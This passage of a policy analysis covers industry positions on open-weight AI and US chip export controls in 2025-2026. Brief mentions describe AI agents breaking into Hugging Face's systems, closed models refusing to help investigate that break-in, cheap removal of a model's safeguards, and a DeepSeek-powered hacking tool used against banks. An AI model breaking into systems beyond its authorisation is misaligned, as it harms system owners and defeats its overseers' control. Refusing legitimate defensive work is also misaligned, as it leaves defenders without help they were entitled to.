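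The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If this means harm that has already happened, a government could act only after a dangerous model's release, when it would be too late to recall the copies. If a failed safety test counts as a demonstration, the government could act before release. The signatories support testing but don't say whether it should be compulsory.

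The letter distinguishes distillation, which developers commonly use to improve and check their own models, from unlawful efforts to copy closed models. It says the government should address those efforts through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and not restrict distillation itself.

Open developers also had reason to worry about rules that weren't aimed at China. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to the broadcaster CNA. No open-weight developer could meet the requirement if it covered downloaded copies, the same problem they had with SB 1047.

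### Who signed, and when

Nvidia's 24 July version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Google and OpenAI first abstained but signed over the following weekend, 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Microsoft's version, posted in August, still bears the date 24 July but lists 273 names, including all three companies. Anthropic is on neither list. The text is the same in both versions, so the later signatories got no changes to it.

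The table counts each name once, by its main business:

| Main business | 24 July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, chip design, servers and network equipment | 2 | 13 |
| Renting out computing, or hosting and running models | 2 | 31 |
| Developing models | 5 | 25 |
| Applications, software tools and other products | 10 | 182 |
| Investing | 3 | 9 |
| Non-profit bodies, trade groups and communities | 3 | 13 |
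| Total | 25 | 273 |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as cloud companies. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, count as model developers because they train their own frontier models, though they earn most of their money in other ways. Website hosts and sellers of programming tools count as software companies. The applications group includes about twenty little-known start-ups by default, but it would still have 59% of the names without them.

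Application and software companies made up about two-thirds of the August list. This doesn't show that they were more opposed to restrictions than other companies, since there are far more of them. Some of the 273 signatories are also linked, so the list represents fewer than 273 independent opinions. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Red Hat to IBM, and start-ups appear alongside their investors. Because signing takes almost no effort, the list is better evidence of what companies were willing to say in public than of how much they would spend to defend that position.

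### What each group would lose

Chip sellers gain from open models because every copy needs hardware. If each of K3's weights takes up one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes of memory, so storing it takes ten processors with 288 gigabytes each, and serving many customers takes more. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* distinguishes companies that sell access to models from companies that sell the hardware for them. Nvidia also has a longer-term reason to support open models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, partly by developing their own, and companies that run open models could eventually replace them as Nvidia's main customers.

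Specialist hosting firms, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, have even more to lose. Their business is running models that other companies trained, and open weights let them do this without the developer's permission. A ban on Chinese models would leave them with less to offer. The large cloud providers have mixed interests because they also resell closed models. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but signed the letter anyway.

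Application firms want lower prices and an alternative to their current supplier, so even a modest price gap between open and closed models gives them a strong reason to oppose a ban on open ones. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a closed model and could move 60% of the work to an open one. Its bill would fall to $420,000 if the open model costs a thirtieth as much, and to $600,000 if it costs a third as much.

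A firm can gain from open models without using them, because they limit what developers of closed models can charge. Suppose an open model costs $1 per million tokens and a closed model is worth $4 more to the firm. The firm will pay at most $5 for the closed model, plus whatever it would cost to switch. If a ban removes the open model and the next alternative is an equally good closed model at $10, the first closed model's developer can charge up to $10. This is why a ban could be worth a lot to Anthropic or OpenAI.

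Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, gave a similar reason for signing. Replit helps people build software with AI but, according to Forlini, doesn't currently make its own models. Catasta told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which companies would welcome given how much they spend on AI. He also said a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that K3 was "pretty exceptional" at design in Replit's early tests.

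The interests of American open-weight developers are the hardest to determine. Reflection, Arcee and Meta would lose from a general restriction but could gain from one that removed only their Chinese competitors. All three signed the first version of the letter. They may have feared that a ban on foreign models would be extended to their own, or believed that open models help everyone. They also had little to lose by signing, since the letter doesn't defend Chinese models by name.

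### How much American companies use Chinese models

In August, open-weight models received 60% of American requests, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of these models were Chinese, according to Uren's (2026) *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. In October, the three most popular models on the service were all Chinese, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

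OpenRouter's customers probably aren't typical. They want to compare models and switch between them, so they are likely to care more about price than a bank with a long contract for Claude. But OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. A congressional report warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

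Token share is also a poor measure of revenue. The congressional report found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If closed models on OpenRouter cost 30 times as much as open ones, the open models' 60% of tokens would account for only about 5% of spending. With a tenfold gap, they would account for 13%. Closed developers can therefore collect most of the revenue on a service like this with a minority of the traffic.

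For the congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Of the three companies, only DoorDash is on the August list of signatories, though Anysphere's new owner, SpaceX, also signed.

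All three said they choose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb complained that closed models offered "limited flexibility". These explanations fit the economic prediction and are more specific than the open letter. But the committees chose companies already known to use Chinese models, so the cases can't show how common the practice is. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* noted that the report also did not establish that using the models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three.

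### What Anthropic proposed instead of a ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post for the company on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because users pay only for the computing needed to run them.

Amodei argued that a ban would not reduce either of the dangers he worries about most. The first is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether American companies can download the model. The worst case might be a model trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

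His second concern is that criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model itself could behave dangerously. He thinks open models from any country may pose more of this risk because developers can't control them after release. But a ban on use by American businesses would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban. Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would limit how powerful a model China could train, and action against large-scale distillation would stop Chinese developers from partly closing the gap by copying. The third measure was mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed and wherever its developer is based. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thought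 testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation. He thought China might cooperate on biological weapons, since it has its own reasons to prevent them.

Amodei did not say in the post what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block such a model in extreme cases. A closed developer might only need to add a filter, but an open developer would have to make the weights themselves safe. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from one recent Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A test that took this into account would be harder for an open model to pass, so the same rule could end up restricting open weights for the most capable models.

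Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and denied that he wanted to decide this in advance. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer. Under his proposal, a developer would have to show that a capable model was safe enough before releasing it, while the signatories of the open letter want the government to show that a restriction is necessary.

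### Whether open models favour defenders

Amodei agreed with the letter that open models increase access and competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

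The signatories' case is mostly about cybersecurity, and the letter does not mention biology. On the day Amodei published his post, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that describes open models as defensive assets. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense". Nvidia argued that defenders respond more slowly when they can't inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. In a recent example, Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused to help.

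In another case, an attacker benefited. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. One case on each side isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

Capability test results have also changed quickly. K3 was well behind the frontier in July. In September an American frontier developer reported that a newer open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Developers of closed models have an interest in this finding, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, judged Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable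 open-weight model so far.

Amodei and the signatories could both be right about different threats. Open models may help a company find a software fault, which it can patch within days. But if a model helps someone make a virus, defenders may not be able to speed up clinical trials or vaccine production enough, even with a model's help. This difference is a reason to test for biological and cyber risks separately, and it weakens the letter's general claim that openness makes AI safer.

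### The charge of self-interest

After Anthropic declined to sign, David Sacks and other critics accused it of regulatory capture. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

He does give up the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. He had also described the same two dangers in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, so he didn't invent them in response to K3. The essay's timing is only modest evidence about his motives, since Chinese open models were already competing with American ones then.

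The measures Amodei supports would also help Anthropic. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and find it harder to copy Claude, and tests would cost Anthropic relatively little because it already runs many of them. His position could therefore reflect sincere concern, commercial interest, or both. Anthropic's support for independent reviews in Massachusetts is better evidence of concern, because those reviews would apply to its own models and add to its costs.

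Critics can say the same of the signatories. Forlini wrote that some of the concern was probably genuine, but that everyone commenting on the ban had a business interest in preventing it. Anthropic is an exception, since it stood to gain sales from a ban. The claim is more accurate for Nvidia, the hosting firms and Replit, which cited national leadership and security to support the position that was also more profitable for them.

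### Why OpenAI signed after holding back

OpenAI sells mostly closed models, so its absence from the first version of the letter was no surprise. Axios had grouped it with Anthropic "against open models" in a headline that summer. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban. OpenAI signed the letter two or three days later.

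A company can warn about open models and sign this letter without contradicting itself. The letter says that open weights carry risks and opposes only "premature" restrictions, so someone who wants dangerous models tested before release could agree with it. A general restriction on open weights would also affect OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

Forlini suggests that OpenAI may also have been wary of a ban because it didn't want officials to gain more power to decide which models a company can offer. In June the government had effectively forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market, citing security concerns. Brockman said OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. In the four-part sum, a ban on K3 would have increased R by weakening a competitor, but a government that can ban models at short notice would have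 reduced V.

Public pressure may have mattered too. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had just broken into, and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI computing power, were among the first 25 signatories. Anthropic drew criticism for staying out, and OpenAI avoided that by signing a letter that commits it to nothing. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained its decision, so there is no good way to tell which of these reasons mattered most. Someone judging only by what OpenAI sells would have expected it not to sign, and it hadn't by 24 July, but it did by the end of that weekend.

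### What Washington did instead of a ban

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relayed American news reports, it covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. Open-weight models could come under review later if their abilities improve sharply. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) noted that the framework left the question of Chinese models unanswered.

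The framework put closed developers at a disadvantage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to spend time on government tests, while developers of open-weight models would not. Amodei had asked for tests that applied to both, and the exemption for open-weight competitors gave him a commercial reason to keep asking.

The government did ban DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from the systems of federal civilian agencies, in an order it made public in October. But according to NDTV, Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, to help people search proposed regulations.

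Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list. A listing mainly restricts what others may export to a company, so it doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading the company's models.

In November, officials discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The plan would discourage use of the models without prohibiting it. Airbnb, for example, would have to tell customers that an Alibaba model was answering their questions. Disclosure takes little staff time, so the main burden on companies would be losing customers who object. It was unclear whether the plan had much support in the administration.

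The two House committees went further in their report of 20 November. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They compared the models to Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to help remove. But they concluded that America had no open-weight alternative that was competitive on price and performance, and proposed a national programme to build one. Such a programme would benefit many signatories of the July letter, which had asked for similar public support.

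None of the report's recommendations had become law when it came out. Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will then replace the Republican chairmen of both committees, and the new chairs may have different priorities. The administration's strongest measure, a rule on rented computing, targeted the training of Chinese models, not their use in America (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

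The threat of restrictions may have influenced at least one company. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, also develops Grok and would presumably like Cursor to use it. Cursor could therefore replace the Chinese models more easily than an application firm not owned by a model developer.

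China could reduce the supply of open models even without an American ban. On 16 October it proposed export controls on advanced AI technology, including models that meet technical thresholds such as 10²⁶ training operations or two trillion parameters, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. China's commerce ministry said certain online AI services would remain outside the controls. American companies might then be able to use the best Chinese models only through the developers' online services, and would lose the control over data and costs that had attracted many of them to open weights.

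## Who opposes export controls on chips and rented computing

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can use to train models such as Kimi K3. Nvidia opposed three attempts to extend these controls between January 2025 and November 2026. Its largest customers were less consistent. Microsoft opposed a rule that limited where it could build data centres, but later that year backed a bill that would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones.

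### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence, where they may go and who may use them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The strictest controls on data-centre chips start at a TPP of 4,800. In October 2023 BIS added a test of performance per square millimetre of silicon, which makes it harder to avoid the controls by selling several small chips in place of a big one. The same update extended licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

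A company must apply for a licence to ship a controlled chip to one of these countries. The outcome depends largely on BIS's policy for that kind of chip and buyer. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. China still cannot buy the newer Blackwell chips.

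BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere outside the United States to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore can't avoid the controls by having chips delivered to its own building in Malaysia.

### Who gains when chips stay at home

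In an invented example, a chip company can make 1,000 chips for $10,000 each. At a price of $40,000, American buyers take 900 and Chinese buyers take 100, so the company makes a profit of $30 million. If the government bans exports, the company has to cut its price to $38,000 to sell the last 100 at home, and its profit falls to $28 million. American buyers save $1.8 million on the 900 chips they would have bought anyway, and they get 100 more.

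An export ban costs a chip seller less during a shortage. If American buyers would take 1,100 chips at $40,000 each, the company can sell everything it makes without exporting, and the ban only determines who gets the last 100. The company still loses the chance to raise its price by letting Chinese buyers bid, but it should object to a ban most once supply has caught up with demand.

Cloud providers benefit as buyers when chips stay in America, but they lose when a rule limits the data centres they can build abroad. Developers such as Anthropic benefit from easier access to computing at home and from slower competitors in China. Foreign cloud companies that rent computing to Chinese customers lose the most, because a strict control can take away both their chips and those customers.

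### How much Nvidia sells to China

Nvidia's annual reports give its sales to China, including Hong Kong. The first controls came in October 2022, a few months before the end of the second year in the table.

| Year to late January | Total revenue, $ billion | China, $ billion | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% |

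Nvidia's sales to China nearly tripled in two years under the controls, though China's share of its total sales fell because sales to other customers grew faster. Nvidia kept selling by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. The 2023 update to the controls restricted two of them, the A800 and H800, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20.

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. Its H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April to about $50 million in the quarter to October. By then the US government had agreed to license H20 sales, but Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

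The H200 has not restored Nvidia's sales in China to their old level. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the US government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers but Nvidia had not yet received any revenue from them. In November The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) still described the licensed shipments as limited. Nvidia has assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecasts.

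Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market could soon be worth $50 billion a year. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, or nearly 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2026. His estimate is a better measure of what Nvidia thinks it is losing than its past Chinese sales are. At the rate in the table's last row, China would bring in about $4.3 billion a quarter, which is less than 4% of revenue in the same three months because Nvidia has grown so much.

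Nvidia's indirect exposure is harder to measure. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, though no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. He took this as a rough sign of how much computing in the region serves Chinese customers. The figure is a poor guide because it is based on where customers are billed. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of revenue to Singapore by billing address but said that products shipped there brought in less than 2%.

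### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world. It would have let the United States and 18 close allies buy chips freely, kept arms-embargoed countries such as China shut out, and limited the quantity that about 120 countries in between could buy.

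Under the rule, a customer in the middle group could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence. Companies from the United States and allied countries could also apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. An American cloud provider with this authorisation had to keep at least half of its computing in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

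Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American leadership by pushing buyers towards other suppliers. Ken Glueck, executive vice-president of Oracle, which rents out computing, objected even more strongly, arguing that the rule would shrink the market for American companies and hand business to Chinese ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, had already made a broader version of this argument in comments to BIS on an earlier rule, saying that overseas buyers account for 75% of US chip sales and help pay for research (SIA, 2024). But that figure covers every kind of chip, and AI chips have had many more American buyers than most.

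Microsoft was more cautious at first. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company could comply. In late February he asked the Trump administration to remove the quantity limits, saying they would make countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland doubt that they could rely on American suppliers. Microsoft was building data centres in several of these countries, so the limits would have restricted its expansion.

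Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked BIS to tighten part of it. The company wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on purchases without a licence, because smugglers could divide a large order into small ones. It also proposed letting middle-group countries with good security buy more chips. As evidence of smuggling, Anthropic cited cases of people hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps or packing them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" and said American companies should concentrate on innovation.

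BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It isn't clear how much the companies influenced the decision, because the new administration also had its own reasons to drop a Biden policy and was negotiating with Gulf states that wanted chips.

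### The bill that divided Nvidia from its customers

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have required chip sellers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill that October.

Nvidia said the bill tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. It denied ever leaving American customers short to serve others, and said that making H20s did not reduce its supply of better chips. Huang later called the bill even more harmful to the United States than the diffusion rule.

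Some of Nvidia's largest customers disagreed. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it did too. Anthropic also supported it. A right to buy first would have helped Microsoft and Amazon if chips were scarce. If chips were plentiful, as Nvidia claimed, the right would have brought them little benefit and Nvidia little harm beyond paperwork and delay.

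These positions show a weakness in the earlier prediction that any company renting out computing should oppose chip controls. Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule, which limited its data centres abroad, and supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have protected its supply at home. Both positions fit its interests only if it is treated as a buyer of chips as well as a seller of computing.

Congress left the bill out of the final defence act in December 2025. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales kept part of the idea by requiring exporters to show that supplying China will not reduce the chip production available to American customers. BIS applies this condition to licences for some older chips, while the bill would have given American buyers a legal right.

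### Why renting escaped the controls

Export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, including hardware, software and technical information. Someone in Shanghai who rents an H100 in Malaysia sends data to it and receives results, but the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS had advised companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited in the cloud industry.

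The October 2023 rule banned unlicensed exports "for" companies headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as local companies built data centres whose computing went to Chinese customers. Smuggling probably accounted for some of the imports, but Chinese developers had less need to smuggle chips that they could apparently rent lawfully.

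Rented chips became important to Chinese developers. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Fedasiuk, citing the White House, said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

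### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule applies while the public can still comment on it. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The embargoed countries also include Russia and Iran.

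The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100 or H200 chips exceed the threshold, as do 334 of the newer B200s. Data centres that share work across a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a training cluster between several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That might be enough to serve a model to customers, but it would be much less useful for training one very large model.

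The chip seller must find out who the data centre's tenants are and collect evidence that the data centre checks who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this evidence, the law presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. The duty continues after the sale, so an operator that bought its chips for a Malaysian bank would need permission before using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

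Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement.

A second part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies.

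The rule favours American cloud providers in two ways. They can keep receiving chips in the five countries without a licence, and the restriction on serving Chinese tenants doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. But the restriction does cover data centres they run abroad, so Microsoft would need a licence to rent a large cluster in Malaysia to ByteDance.

BIS also claims that some of this was already illegal, because the 2023 rule covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers to regulate renting. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. Companies that challenge the new rule in court may therefore have a serious argument that BIS exceeded its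 powers.

### Why the rule came in November

Commerce had considered regulating remote access for years. In its announcement, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). This unusual wording suggests a dispute within the government.

The immediate cause of the rule seems to have been an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and rented computing to Chinese companies. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the treasury secretary publicly criticised Commerce for acting too slowly. The rule followed four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

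Companies had expected a similar rule. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on the day Huang resigned that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve overseas computing before a rule arrived. The scandal therefore probably affected the rule's date and strictness more than its basic idea.

### How companies and host governments responded

Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, The Tech Portal reported, citing Gizmodo. Earlier in November, Nvidia had also told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That condition resembles BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but is much looser than the new rule. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them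 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's condition, but now needs a licence to rent them more than 757.

After the rule took effect, Nvidia told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia halts server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that one person familiar with the decision called it a stopgap until the government explains how to get licences, and said American-owned operators appeared to be exempt. The halt looks more like caution than protest, since the rule makes sellers liable for tenants they have never met.

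Local cloud companies were hit harder. An executive at one provider complained of "sheer chaos" because nobody knew how to apply for a licence while the 90 days were running out. Some banks stopped providing about $500 million in credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to rent computing to ByteDance. Fedasiuk expected the cost of compliance to be modest, since operators should already know who their customers are. That may be right for an operator with few Chinese tenants, but Aolani could lose its main customer on the project because of the rule.

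The large American cloud providers have less reason to object, and some could gain customers from local competitors that can't get chips. Their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027, should show their positions more clearly than press reports have so far. Foreign operators may be reluctant to complain publicly, because one that says it will lose a large Chinese tenant could be admitting to what BIS now considers a past violation.

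Malaysia and Singapore had distanced themselves from evasion before the rule came out. Malaysia's trade ministry said it welcomed investment in data centres but would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Both countries have billions of dollars of data-centre investment at stake, so it is in their interest to keep access to chips. They also have reason to avoid a public fight. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

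### Whether opposition falls once the revenue has gone

Nvidia kept opposing export controls after mid-2025 even as China's share of its revenue fell, which suggests that current sales to China were not its only motive. China provided 13% of its revenue when it attacked the diffusion rule and much less when it fought the GAIN AI Act. When it lobbied against limits on remote access, its forecasts assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

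One reason may be that some of the revenue had moved. Megaspeed alone bought about $2.4 billion of chips a year, about a seventh of Nvidia's sales to all of China in the year to January 2025. A rule on renting threatened sales Nvidia still had, though it would not record them as Chinese.

Nvidia also had future sales to defend. Each new restriction makes it harder for the company to return to the Chinese market, and the H20 and H200 decisions showed that lobbying for a return could work, at least in Washington. A company that has already lost its sales may even be freer to lobby, because the government has little left to take away. Huang may also believe what he says about the national interest. Nvidia would keep objecting under any of these explanations, so its persistence isn't evidence for one over the others.

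### Do controls slow rivals or create them?

Huang has argued that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology, as The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) notes. Developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA have little reason to switch while they can still buy its chips. If they can't, Chinese chip makers such as Huawei gain customers who help them improve. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

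Nvidia's loss of its Chinese customers doesn't show that Chinese chips were good enough to replace Nvidia's. The loss also had more than one cause. Beijing was promoting its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying H20s that Washington was willing to license. If China intends to stop relying on American chips anyway, American sales may only delay that.

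Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that chips are the main thing holding Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said much the same in 2024, telling an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese supply also looked small in June 2025, when the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he warned that China was catching up quickly. BIS enforces the controls, so it had an interest in showing that they worked, and the estimate is now well over a year old.

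The best evidence from 2026 is what Chinese developers did when they had a choice. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips, which China can't legally import. His report, published on social media, needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with Fedasiuk's account of K3 and with the rush to reserve overseas computing. If developers could get enough equally good chips at home, they would have little reason to rent American ones in Thailand and risk losing access.

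This also weakens the common argument that strong Chinese models prove the controls have failed. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented Nvidia chips, K3 shows that the controls had a gap, but it gives little evidence of what Moonshot could have done without those chips.

Nvidia's argument about dependence is also strongest for rented chips. A Chinese developer depends on Nvidia's CUDA software whether it buys or rents chips, but rented chips stay outside China and the operator can cut off access. The drawback for Washington is that a model trained on rented chips is just as capable, and the developer keeps it after the rental ends.

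Both sides could be right, but about different periods. A chip shortage can hold back Chinese developers for the next few years while giving Huawei the customers and money to compete with Nvidia later. Anthropic has more to gain from slower Chinese developers and Nvidia has more to lose from a stronger Huawei, so each has a reason to stress the period that suits it.

The Institute for Progress's estimate gives a rough idea of the short-term stakes. If remote access provides a quarter of China's AI computing and the new rule removes all of it, China's remaining supply would have to grow by a third to make up the loss. If the rule had come a year later, when the share might have been a third, the remaining supply would have had to grow by half. The real loss will be smaller, because BIS may grant some licences and will not catch every violation. Its size depends heavily on enforcement, which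 Fedasiuk considered the main uncertainty about the rule.

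## Who opposes controls on access to the models themselves

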